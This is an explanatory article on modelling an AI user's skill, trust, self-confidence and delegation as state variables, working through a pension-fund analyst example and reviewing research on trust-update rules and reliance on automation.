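# Modelling a user's skill, trust and dependence as state variables in human-AI interaction

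## What it means to treat a user's skill, trust and dependence as a state

As people use an AI system repeatedly, they come to expect more or less of it, hand over more or less of their work, and may get better or worse at doing that work alone. One way to study these changes is to give the user a *human state*, which is the set of facts about a user, carried from one interaction to the next, that a model uses to predict what the user does and can do. Each component is a *state variable*, with a value at each time and a rule for how it changes. Engineers have long described machines this way. For example, an aircraft's current position and speed, together with the controls, determine where it will be a second later. Researchers on human-AI interaction now describe people in the same format.

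As an example, an analyst at a pension fund answers twenty questions about company accounts every working day and has an AI assistant for a year. She can answer a question herself, or give it to the assistant and then either accept or check its answer. Six variables, each ranging from 0 to 1, describe her on day $t$.

| Symbol | Variable | What it means for the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| $S_t$ | Skill | Share of questions she would get right without the assistant |
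| $T_t$ | Trust | Share she expects the assistant to get right |
| $C_t$ | Self-confidence | Share she expects to get right alone |
| $D_t$ | Delegation level | Share of questions she hands over |
| $V_t$ | Checking rate | Share of the assistant's answers she verifies |
| $A_t$ | Reliance awareness | How closely her own account of her reliance, and of what the assistant contributes, matches the facts |

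Two more quantities matter, though neither is part of her state. $R$ is the assistant's actual reliability, here 0.9. $Y_t$ is *assisted performance*, the share of questions that she and the assistant get right together.

Delegation also happens inside a single task. *Offloading Score* (2026) measures this by estimating how a person would have done the task without AI and computing the fraction of steps the tool saved. Counting whole questions is simpler for the analyst.

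### States, transitions and observations

A state-space model has a state, a rule that carries the state forward, and observations that reveal it imperfectly. Writing $X_t$ for the six variables together:

$$X_{t+1} = f(X_t, U_t) + \text{noise}, \qquad O_t = g(X_t, U_t) + \text{noise}.$$

$U_t$ stands for everything that happens that day, including the questions, the assistant's answers, the screen layout and any feedback. Suppose that on Monday the analyst hands the assistant twelve of her twenty questions and notices a bad mistake in its answers. Her trust drops a little, and she has practised on only eight questions. The function $f$, called the *transition rule*, computes the altered values with which she starts Tuesday.

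$O_t$ is what a researcher can record: the log of questions she handed over, her finished answers, a trust rating on a questionnaire. Her skill and trust are *latent variables*, which the researcher can't observe directly and has to infer. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reviews earlier work on reliance, including models in which observed behaviour arises from latent states.

Wu, Zhang and Jokinen tested such inference in *Detecting Changes in Mental Models during Interaction*. Ten people searched simulated warehouse boxes for particular kinds of waste, using four sensors. For the first five rounds, each person had a table that left out one sensor; then everyone got the full table. A program estimated which table each person was using from button clicks alone. Its accuracy rose over the early rounds, fell when the tables changed, and recovered as new clicks came in. Accuracy fell because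 the program carries earlier evidence forward, which makes its estimate steadier while the person stays the same but slower to adjust when the person changes. Any estimate of the analyst's trust or skill would face the same trade-off.

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) presents the most general version of the format for AI users. Its illustrative state has components for competence, judgment, reliance, motivation or metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), acquired bias, and agency. One equation gives the user's current assisted output and another gives their later state, so a good result now does not show how the interaction affected the person. The paper proposes that a study estimate only the components that matter in its field and for which it has a defensible test.

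### What earns a place in the state

A fact about the analyst belongs in her state only if it persists, changes with use, and improves the prediction of her later behaviour. A headache that affects Tuesday's answers but is gone by Wednesday doesn't persist. Her native language persists, but using AI doesn't change it, so a model would treat it as a fixed characteristic. Her total number of queries persists and grows with use, but it may not improve the prediction once the model includes her current trust and skill.

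Prediction is the demanding requirement, because a state is supposed to summarise the past. If $X_t$ is complete, knowing what happened before day $t$ should not improve a forecast that already uses $X_t$. Researchers can test this with data by comparing forecasts with and without a candidate variable.

Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, offers a more practical way to tell a state from a setting, which is to try to undo it. The pension fund can remove the assistant from the analyst's screen overnight, but that alone won't restore a skill that faded while she was using it.

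By that standard, skill is clearly a state variable, but delegation is harder to classify. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models the learner's state with two variables, latent skill and the fraction of tasks the learner delegates. Latent skill determines expected performance without AI and is distinct from the score on any particular task. Huang and Vishnoi interpret the delegated fraction as an evolving tendency to rely on AI. Skill grows with practice and decays with delegation, while delegation grows when the AI appears to outperform the learner. Heydari, by contrast, treats actual delegation as behaviour that follows from the person's state and the way the work is organised.

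*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* describes a classic view in which people compare their trust in the automation with their confidence in themselves, and rely on the automation when trust is higher. If that comparison fully determined reliance, $D_t$ would follow from $T_t$ and $C_t$, and a model could drop it from the state. The model needs $D_t$ only if past delegation affects current delegation when trust and self-confidence stay fixed, and the same condition applies to checking.

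### Origins in the study of automation

Researchers studied these variables long before AI assistants existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined industrial plants where automatic controllers ran the process and a human operator stood by to take over. Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. People also retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they seldom use it. Operators tend to be called on after something has already gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training. The paper draws on industrial experience and earlier studies, and has no equation for how fast skill declines. But it does describe the essential structure,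 in which delegating now lowers skill later and nobody notices the loss until the skill is needed.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. *Use* is an operator voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped, commonly because it has given too many false alarms. *Abuse* is when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. A model based on these distinctions should not treat less reliance as automatically better, because an analyst who ignores a good assistant is also making a mistake.

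*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, treats trust as the link between a user's experience with a system and their reliance on it. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, and describes it as a variable that depends on history. In this account, trust and reliance form a loop. People tend not to use a system they distrust, so they see little of what it can do and their trust has little chance to grow. Later researchers fitted update rules to data to model how far a single success or failure moves trust.

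Lee and See also gave the field its standard terms for describing whether trust is appropriate. *Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and the automation's actual capability. For the analyst, $T_t = 0.9$ would be perfectly calibrated; above that she overtrusts the assistant, and below it she distrusts it. *Resolution* is how finely her trust separates different levels of capability. Suppose the assistant gets 98% of simple lookups and 82% of forecasts right, and she meets equal numbers of both. If her trust is 0.9 for every question, it matches the assistant's average accuracy but is too low for lookups and too high for forecasts. Calibration therefore needs to be defined separately for each task.

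### Distinctions that a model has to keep

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. The analyst may trust the assistant and still not use it because setting it up takes too long, or doubt it and accept its answer anyway because the report is due in ten minutes. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that correlated people's trust with their "dependence" (here called reliance) and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. Trust questionnaires and usage logs are therefore poor substitutes for each other.

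Reliance differs from overreliance, which means accepting an answer one should have rejected. If the analyst accepts twenty answers and eighteen are correct, she has relied on the assistant twenty times and overrelied at most twice. The number may be lower because it isn't always clear which answers she should have rejected. If she gets 70% right alone, the assistant gets 90% right, and nothing marks the two wrong answers as suspect, accepting everything may be her best policy. Lee and See accept that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though some outcomes will be wrong. A count of accepted errors therefore can't show by itself that her trust is badly calibrated.

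Skill and assisted performance diverge most easily, because an employer usually sees only assisted performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a study with weak measures may show that scores rose with AI, but cannot provide credible evidence that human capability improved. Measuring skill requires a *probe task*, which the analyst does without the assistant.

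That leaves *functional dependence*, the gap between assisted performance and what the user achieves without the AI, which people often mistake for loss of skill. A little algebra helps here. Suppose the questions the analyst hands over are no harder than the ones she keeps, and suppose (generously) that whenever she checks a wrong answer she spots the error and then answers the question herself with her usual skill. Then

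$$Y_t = (1-D_t)\,S_t + D_t\,[R + (1-R)\,V_t S_t], \qquad F_t = Y_t - S_t,$$

where $F_t$ is functional dependence. Here are four versions of the analyst, with $R = 0.9$ throughout.

| | Skill | Delegation | Checking | Assisted performance | Functional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Year's end, more delegation | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
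| Year's end, less skill | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Year's end, more delegation and some checking | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.21 |

The middle two rows have the same functional dependence, but only one of those analysts has lost any skill. The other has found more uses for a good tool. In the last row, checking raises functional dependence because it improves the analyst's assisted work and leaves her unaided work unchanged. A large $F_t$ therefore shows how much her employer would lose in an outage, but not whether the assistant has harmed her.

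Detecting harm requires comparing skill with something other than assisted performance. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a drift rate, which is the change in performance between two tests taken without the AI, divided by the time between them. It is zero for the analyst in the second row and −0.10 per year for the analyst in the third, so it distinguishes the cases that $F_t$ does not. Their "dependency ratio", the AI's standalone performance divided by joint performance, is less useful here because it omits the person's unaided performance. They have tested these measures only in simulation.

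Even the drift rate can miss skill that a user would have gained without the AI. Suppose the analyst's skill goes from 0.70 to 0.72 over the year, while a similar colleague without the assistant goes from 0.70 to 0.80. The analyst's skill hasn't declined, but it is 0.08 below where practice might have taken it. As Heydari points out, taking the AI away shows what a person can do now, not what they could have done had they never used it. To estimate that, a study needs a comparison group that spent the same year working without the AI.

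### Whether dependence needs a variable of its own

$F_t$ follows from skill, delegation, checking and the assistant's reliability, so adding it to the state would not improve predictions. On this account, dependence is a summary of those variables.

Functional dependence doesn't capture chronic use, which people seem to count as a form of dependence. When *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) asked young adults about dependence on AI, they pointed to delegation and efficiency, but also to turning to a chatbot habitually and in every context, whether or not it suits. If the analyst handed over every question without checking but was exactly as accurate as the assistant, $F_t$ would be zero.

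Habit could belong in the state if past use made a user more likely to delegate even when her trust and self-confidence were unchanged. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a result that looks like this in *The efficiency-gain illusion*. In one experiment with 592 participants, some had to do two short tasks with a chatbot, others had to do them alone, and a control group had no initial tasks. Everyone then got two easy tasks, about as hard as adding 27 and 56, and could choose whether to use the chatbot. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone.

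It isn't clear that this is habit, though. The people who had started with AI were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, so a changed belief about the tool might explain their choices without any new variable. The researchers asked about this belief only after the choices, so it is hard to say which came first. They mention inertia as a possible explanation. However, they measured the choices within the same session, and a habit that lasted only twenty minutes would be of little use as a state variable in a model of a year's work.

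The other candidate is persistence, the willingness to keep trying. Skill, defined as expected performance without the AI, already includes it, because a question the analyst abandons counts as one she didn't get right. Modelling persistence separately makes sense if giving up and getting things wrong respond differently to AI use or to attempts at repair. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then removed it and counted how many of the last three problems they skipped. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20% and the control group 11%. But the rule for excluding participants may have kept weaker ones in the AI group, because their correct answers could have come from the assistant.

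The second experiment fixed this with a pretest, and the difference in skipping shrank to 10% against 7%, which was not statistically significant. The difference in problems solved (71% against 77%) was significant. These figures imply that the AI group solved about 79% of the problems they attempted and the control group about 83%, so giving up probably accounts for only part of the shortfall. The results make persistence a plausible candidate, but both experiments took only about 15 minutes, which is too short to show that a change in persistence carries over to the next day.

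## How trust in an AI changes with experience

Much of the research on how trust changes goes back to an experiment that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992. Participants ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant and could control parts of it by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. According to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, each participant did 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. On one day a pump failed during a single trial, and on another day it failed during every trial. Lee (1992) reports in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* that the effects of both kinds of fault spread over several trials.

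Lee and Moray described this with a transfer function, an equation that turns a history of inputs into an output. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, write it out. In slightly different notation, it is

$$T_t = \phi_1 T_{t-1} + a\,(q_t + \phi_2\, q_{t-1}) + b\,(z_t + \phi_3\, z_{t-1}) + \text{noise},$$

where $q_t$ is the plant's performance on trial $t$ and $z_t$ records any fault. The coefficient $\phi_1$ is the share of the previous trial's trust that carries over. Faults have their own coefficient $b$, so a fault can lower trust by more than the lost output would explain.

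With the invented values $\phi_1 = 0.7$, $\phi_3 = 0$ and $b = -2$, a single fault leaves trust 2 points lower than it would otherwise have been on the trial where it happens, and 1.4, 1.0 and 0.7 points lower on the next three. If the fault continues, these effects add up and the loss approaches 6.7 points. The same equation therefore covers both the single and the continuing faults that participants met.

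The equation doesn't keep predicted trust between 1 and 10. And because $\phi_1$ is constant, the fiftieth fault reduces predicted trust by exactly as much as the first.

### Three other update rules

The simplest alternative is error correction. Return to the analyst at the pension fund, but let $t$ count questions instead of days, and let $y_t$ be 1 when the assistant gets a question right and 0 when it gets it wrong. After each question she moves her trust part of the way toward what she has just seen:

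$$T_t = T_{t-1} + \eta\,(y_t - T_{t-1}).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is the fraction of the gap she closes. At $\eta = 0.1$, an experience loses half its influence after about seven more questions. If the assistant's reliability stays constant, her trust fluctuates around that reliability.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use a Beta distribution instead. This is a probability distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and its shape depends on two positive numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A success adds $w^s$ to $\alpha$, a failure adds $w^f$ to $\beta$, and predicted trust is the mean:

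$$T_t = \frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_t + \beta_t}.$$

Suppose successes have a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 3. The analyst starts at (2, 2), so her trust is 0.5. Eight correct answers bring her to (10, 2) and raise her trust to 0.83. One wrong answer then moves her to (10, 5) and lowers it to 0.67. She needs 15 more correct answers, ending at (25, 5), to return to 0.83.

In general, the number of successes that make up for one failure is

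$$\frac{w^f}{w^s} \times \frac{T}{1-T},$$

where $T$ is trust just before the failure. In the example this is 3 × 5. Only the 3 comes from the heavier weight on failures. The 5 comes from how high her trust already was, so she would need five correct answers to recover even if she weighed successes and failures equally.

Trust changes less with each answer as experience accumulates. An analyst at (100, 20) also has trust of 0.83, but the same wrong answer lowers it only to 0.81, though she still needs 15 correct answers to recover. So two people with equal trust can react very differently to the same mistake. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that the pair $(\alpha, \beta)$ completely summarises past experience. The mean alone leaves out the amount of evidence, so if this rule is right, $T_t$ needs a second variable to record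 it.

With equal weights the Beta rule is also a form of error correction, in which the learning rate shrinks as evidence accumulates. Unequal weights introduce a lasting bias. For a system with constant reliability $R$, Guo and Yang show that trust settles at

$$\frac{R\,w^s}{R\,w^s + (1-R)\,w^f}.$$

If the assistant is right 90% of the time and the weights are 1 and 3, this is 0.75, so the analyst would undertrust the assistant no matter how long she used it.

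The remaining family treats trust as a quantity that moves linearly with Gaussian noise. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) uses this form for people working with a robot that clears a table. It has separate coefficients for each outcome $e$ (the robot succeeds, the robot fails, or the person intervenes):

$$T_t = m_e\,T_{t-1} + c_e + \text{noise}.$$

Error correction is the special case where $m_e = 1 - \eta$ for both success and failure, with $c_e = \eta$ after a success and 0 after a failure. The Gaussian form has the same problem at the boundaries as Lee and Moray's equation, but it makes inference easy. If trust ratings are also noisy, a researcher can use a Kalman filter, which weights the model's forecast and each new rating by how certain they are. Suppose the forecast is 0.80 with variance 0.01, and the analyst reports 0.60 on a scale whose noise has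 variance 0.03. The filter gives the rating a weight of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.03), or 0.25, and the estimate becomes 0.75. This update has the same form as error correction, but it revises the researcher's estimate of the analyst's trust, while the earlier rule describes how the analyst revises her estimate of the assistant.

| Rule | Inertia | Why a failure may move trust further | Where trust settles at constant reliability $R$ |
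|---|---|---|---|
| Time-series regression | Constant | Faults have their own coefficient | Depends on the fitted coefficients |
| Error correction | Constant | High trust has further to fall than to rise | Around $R$ |
| Weighted Beta | Grows with experience | High trust has further to fall, and failures can weigh more | Below $R$ if failures weigh more |
| Linear Gaussian | Constant for each outcome | Each outcome has its own coefficients | Depends on the fitted coefficients |

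### What counts as experience

All these rules need a starting value, which the AI's reputation can influence. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which people classified ships with an automated aid. In one, the experimenters told participants at the start that the aid had historically been 90% reliable. The fitted starting estimates were 0.77 to 0.84 in that experiment and 0.58 to 0.78 in the other two. These were separate experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive. In the Beta rule, a reputation can affect both the starting level of trust and how firmly the user holds it. Starting values of (2, 2) and (20, 20) both mean trust of 0.5, but the second takes far more evidence to shift.

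Trust in an AI also depends on a person's disposition. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people estimated, before seeing an AI do a task, how likely it was to answer correctly. Their estimates were about 8 percentage points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general propensity to trust automation.

What should count as a success or a failure is less obvious. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) updates a Beta model at every moment of a task instead of once at the end. In one run, estimated trust fell while the robot was approaching an obstacle too quickly, a drop that the model would not have captured if it had recorded only that the robot completed the task.

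The analyst also has to notice failures for them to affect her trust. Suppose she checks a third of the assistant's answers, always catches the errors in those, and assumes the rest are correct. With $R = 0.9$, she sees failures on only 3.3% of questions. If failures weigh three times as much as successes, her trust settles at 0.91, very close to $R$, because the errors she misses offset the extra weight she gives to the ones she catches. This close match depends on the numbers chosen. Her trust would settle at 0.75 if she checked every answer and climb toward 1 if she checked none.

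### Whether failures really weigh more

Researchers often report that failures change trust more than successes do. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found this in 75 people who did 40 trials of a memory task with an automated aid. It also found an outcome bias (judging a decision by how things turned out) and a contrast effect (judging an event against what came just before it). So the same mistake by an AI may reduce trust by different amounts, depending on what preceded it and whether it did harm.

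Trust can fall more after a failure than it rises after a success even if people weigh the two equally. Under error correction with $\eta = 0.1$, which treats both outcomes identically, a success raises trust of 0.8 by 0.02 and a failure lowers it by 0.08. Most systems in these experiments work most of the time, so trust is usually high and has more room to fall than to rise. Similarly, in the table-clearing study, the higher people's trust was, the more it fell after a failure and the less it rose after a success.

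Better evidence comes from models that estimate the two weights separately. Guo and Yang studied 39 people supervising four simulated drones and found that the failure weight was generally larger than the success weight. In the fine-grained robot study, the fitted weights were 3.79 for success and 4.54 for failure, a ratio of only 1.2. In a simple count of successes and failures, that ratio would hold trust at 0.88 for a system that is right 90% of the time. Failures do seem to count for more than successes, but the 3-to-1 ratio in the worked example is much higher than the one in the robot study, and the ratio probably varies a lot between people and tasks.

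### How the rules fare against data

Guo and Yang's participants each did 100 trials in about an hour and reported their trust after every one. The researchers gave the model a participant's first ten ratings and then every tenth rating, and used it to predict the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, its typical error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for a regression like Lee and Moray's and 0.139 for OPTIMo, a model that treats trust as a hidden variable. The comparison put OPTIMo at a slight disadvantage because it normally also uses the person's behaviour, whereas here all three models used the drones' performance without it.

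The Beta model didn't fit everyone. Guo and Yang sorted their participants into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust responded to performance and then settled, "oscillators", whose trust kept swinging, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low however well the drones performed. They also list an important limitation: the model assumes the system's ability never changes.

Strickland and colleagues tested trust without that assumption. They used data from 240 people who, after each ship, estimated the probability that the aid would classify the next one correctly. In most conditions the aid's reliability shifted without warning, for example from 90% to 30% and back. An equal-weight Beta model did badly because it gives the first ship and the latest ship the same influence, whereas people responded strongly to what had just happened.

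A two-speed version of error correction performed best in seven of the eight conditions. It tracks a slow estimate, with average learning rates between 0.01 and 0.04, and a fast one, with rates between 0.11 and 0.44. The slow estimate normally determines the answer, but the fast one does when the two differ by more than a threshold. A single learning rate couldn't reproduce both the jump after the latest outcome and the gradual drift across many trials.

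The choice of rule matters when the assistant's reliability changes. Suppose the analyst starts with trust of 0.5 and the assistant then gets 90 of 100 questions right. An equal-weight Beta rule starting from (2, 2) and error correction with $\eta = 0.03$ both predict trust of about 0.88. If an update then cuts the assistant's reliability to 50%, after 40 more questions the Beta rule predicts trust of 0.78 and error correction predicts about 0.61. Someone who expects the system to change has good reason to discount old evidence, so a strong response to recent events isn't necessarily a mistake.

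None of the rules that Strickland and colleagues compared gave failures a separate weight, so their result is evidence against counting successes and failures equally, but not directly against Guo and Yang's version, which weights them separately. The best model also varied widely between people. Among those whose data clearly favoured one model, one of the two error-correction rules was best for 26% to 61%, depending on the condition, and a model with no updating was best for 7% to 47%.

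The order of people's experiences also affected their trust when Dekarske and colleagues had 80 people search a grid alongside automated searchers of varying ability. A time-series model moderately improved predictions of the next trust rating, and it worked better for the group whose searchers changed in ability from trial to trial.

### When reliability rises or falls

The rules predict different levels of trust when a system slowly improves or deteriorates. A 300-trial experiment could use six blocks of 50, with reliability rising from 50% to 100% in ten-point steps for one group and falling from 100% to 50% for the other. With the analyst's weights and starting point, the Beta rule predicts that both groups end with trust of exactly 0.50, because they see the same number of successes and failures and the rule ignores their order. Error correction with $\eta = 0.03$ predicts that the rising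 group ends at about 0.97 and the falling group at about 0.53.

An experiment in the journal *Human Factors* used this design, and neither prediction came true. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange, with advice from an automated aid. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) reports that trust fell in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving. When the researchers started a further group at 70% instead of 50%, trust did rise along with reliability. A bad enough start may do lasting damage to trust. But participants got no feedback on whether the aid was right, and the colours were split 51 to 49, so many of them probably couldn't tell that the aid was improving and had few observed successes from which to update their trust.

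In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) showed 80 participants the correct answer after every trial, so a lack of feedback cannot explain their results. The group that started with a reliable aid trusted it more throughout, and neither group's trust changed significantly as the aid's reliability rose or fell. This is a problem for all the rules above, which predict that trust will change a lot over 300 trials with visible outcomes.

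It also conflicts with the ship-classification data, where average estimates did follow reliability, with a lag. The wording of the question may explain part of the difference. Strickland and colleagues analysed answers to a question about the probability that the next classification would be correct, which invites people to keep a running estimate. Holland and Neyedli asked people about their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated system", which a person may answer from a settled attitude. This is a guess, because no participant in these studies answered both questions.

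Starting values also matter most in the *Feedback-based Dynamic Trust Model*, from *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations* (Fer, Lafond and colleagues, 2025). The study spread its trials over five sessions two days apart, which is unusual and closer to how people use an assistant at work. In each session, 53 participants looked for soldiers in 30 images with advice from an AI, and the next day some received feedback on the AI's performance or explanations of particular cases. The model is a decision tree, which predicts a trust rating by sorting cases through yes-or-no splits. Its inputs include how often the AI disagreed with the person's first answer, how often the person's final answer matched the AI's, and running totals of past disagreement and feedback.

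The final version of the tree explained 70% of the variance in trust ratings. Adding the running totals raised the share explained from 65% to about 69%, so accumulated experience adds some predictive information. But removing initial trust from a 12-variable version lowered the share by 18 percentage points, and removing the participant's identity number lowered it by 9. Removing any other variable didn't lower it by much more than 2. Because the tree uses identity numbers, its accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would predict a new user's trust. The researchers also left out the first session, when ratings varied most and trust was probably changing fastest.

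### One trust value or one for each task

The analyst might have a single trust value for the whole assistant, even if it is better at lookups than at forecasts.

Biswas and colleagues tested this with a simulated AI that was 30% accurate at detecting grammatical errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. All 240 participants did ten trials of each task, in varying orders, and saw the correct answer every time. Trust would carry over completely from one task to the next if people trusted the AI as a whole, and not at all if they trusted it separately for each task.

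Trust carried over only partly from one task to the next. For each additional 10 points of belief in the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, people started the next about 3 points higher (4 in a simpler regression). Two users who finished a task with trust of 0.9 and 0.3 would therefore start the next about 0.18 apart, compared with 0.6 if trust carried over fully.

Part of this could be that some people rate everything highly. But the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task also predicted people's starting belief on the next one when the regression left out their earlier ratings. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks, so a tendency to rate generously can't explain that result. When the regression included the earlier ratings, actual accuracy had no further predictive power, which suggests that it affects the next starting belief only through the impression it leaves.

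Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover of trust between tasks as a bias, which seems too strict. Participants couldn't know that the researchers had set the three accuracies independently, and an AI's performance on one task is often some evidence about its performance on another. A reasonable user would keep a general impression of the system plus a separate adjustment for each task, and would rely more on the adjustment as they gained experience with the task. The experiment shows that carryover exists, but ten trials per task are too few to show how long it lasts.

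Within each task, people updated in the right direction but only about half as far as an equal-weight Beta rule prescribes. In the ship-classification results, people instead reacted too strongly to the latest outcome. A roughly constant learning rate could explain both findings. With a starting weight of 4, the Beta rule moves trust by a fifth of the gap between current trust and the latest outcome after the first trial, and by a fourteenth after the tenth, so a person with a constant rate of 0.05 underreacts throughout those ten trials. By the hundredth trial, the rule moves trust by less than a hundredth of the gap, so the same person overreacts. No experiment here tested this explanation, but a long run of trials with a stable AI could.

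Whether a model needs separate trust values for different capabilities depends on what it has to predict. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) considers vehicles that give route advice, explain hazards and drive through one conversational interface. Feng argues that a single shared value may be enough if the model lets the same level of trust lead to different choices for different capabilities. Separate values become worthwhile when they explain important differences that the shared model would miss even after refitting. It is unclear whether good route advice makes people more willing to let the car drive, and Feng suggests testing this by varying the quality of the advice and the driving separately. An equivalent test for the analyst would be to improve the assistant's lookups, leave its forecasts unchanged, and see whether she accepts more forecasts.

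### When ratings and behaviour disagree

So far, trust has mostly meant a rating that people report. Ratings depend on what the experimenter asks. Lee and Moray, for example, told participants to judge the plant's predictability and dependability as well as their faith and trust in it, which Dekarske and colleagues note may have tied the ratings more closely to the plant's performance. A critic could say that behaviour is the better guide, since a trust model is ultimately meant to predict it.

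Holland and colleagues directly compared reported trust with reliance. They repeated the colour task with 80 participants, but this time each person gave a first answer, saw the aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer. They measured reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person switched to the aid's answer. Reported trust stayed flat whether the aid was improving or deteriorating. Reliance tended to rise in the group with the improving aid and fall in the group with the deteriorating one. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant, although neither trend was significant on its own. A trust curve based on ratings would therefore have a different shape from one based on behaviour.

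The behavioural curve may still not show how trust changes, because people's reliance can follow the aid's reliability even if they learn nothing about the aid. Suppose people's first answers are right 75% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the aid's. They will be right in three-quarters of their disagreements with an aid that is 50% reliable, but in none of their disagreements with one that is 100% reliable. If people are more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, and switch only when they feel unsure, they will switch more often as the aid improves, even if their trust in it never changes. To separate this effect from a change in trust, a researcher would need to record people's confidence in each first answer and compare how often they switched at the same level of confidence early and late in the experiment.

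## How trust and self-confidence turn into delegation

Whether the analyst at the pension fund delegates a question may depend on whether she trusts the assistant more than herself. Lee and Moray put this comparison into an equation in 1994, after further experiments with their simulated pasteurisation plant. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, restate it. In slightly different notation, it is

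$$D_t = \phi\,D_{t-1} + a\,(T_t - C_t) + b\,K + \text{noise},$$

where $D_t$ is the share of time for which an operator uses automatic control on trial $t$, $T_t$ and $C_t$ are trust and self-confidence, and $K$ is the operator's personal bias toward manual work. The coefficient $\phi$ is the share of the previous trial's use that carries over.

Suppose $\phi = 0.6$ and $a = 0.5$ (invented values), and an operator's trust falls by 0.4 relative to their self-confidence and stays there. Their use of the automation is 0.20 lower on that trial, 0.32 lower on the next, and eventually 0.50 lower. Past use therefore helps predict present use even when the equation already includes the current ratings.

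In the dissertation behind this work, Lee found that a time-series model of trust and self-confidence, combined with individual biases, explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in operators' use of three automatic controllers. The result held in another experiment with different faults. There, the biases also corresponded to the operators' general attitudes toward automation, so they were probably more than residual error.

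These figures are high, but they don't measure how much trust and self-confidence contribute by themselves. If an operator leaves the automation on all day, a model that includes past use will predict that behaviour well, whatever the operator thinks of the automation.

### Extended decision field theory

A straight-line equation also fits operators' behaviour poorly, since they seldom used the automation for only part of a trial. In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) offer an explanation based on decision field theory. In this psychological model, a person weighs possible outcomes and a preference builds up until it crosses a threshold. The original theory covers single decisions, but Gao and Lee link many decisions, so that each choice affects what the person observes before the next one.

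In their model, the analyst has a belief $B_t$ about the assistant's capability, which is separate from her trust. If $R_t$ is its true capability,

$$B_t = \begin{cases} B_{t-1} + \dfrac{1}{b_1}\,(R_{t-1} - B_{t-1}) & \text{if she can see how it performs,} \\[2ex] B_{t-1} + \dfrac{1}{b_0}\,(B_0 - B_{t-1}) & \text{if she cannot.} \end{cases}$$

The first line corrects errors in her belief about capability. $b_1$ describes how well the interface conveys that capability. At 1 she sees it perfectly, at 2 she closes half the gap between her belief and the actual capability at each step, and at 100 she barely notices a gradual change. The second line moves her belief back toward its starting value $B_0$ whenever she has no new information.

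Trust then follows belief, with some delay:

$$T_t = (1-s)\,T_{t-1} + s\,B_t + \text{noise}.$$

Self-confidence $C_t$ follows the same equations, with the analyst's own capability in place of the assistant's. Her preference is the difference between the two,

$$P_t = T_t - C_t.$$

The user switches from the assistant to manual work when $P_t$ falls below $-\theta$, and switches back when $P_t$ rises above $\theta$. Otherwise, she continues with her current way of working.

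Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 38 four-minute trials. Faults of growing size affected the automatic control in one series of trials and the manual control in another. Some participants heard sounds that tracked the state of the plant, while others heard unrelated noise. Gao and Lee used the model to simulate 100 operators over 28 of the trials. It explained 74% to 79% of the variance in how operators divided their time, depending on the sound and the order of the faults.

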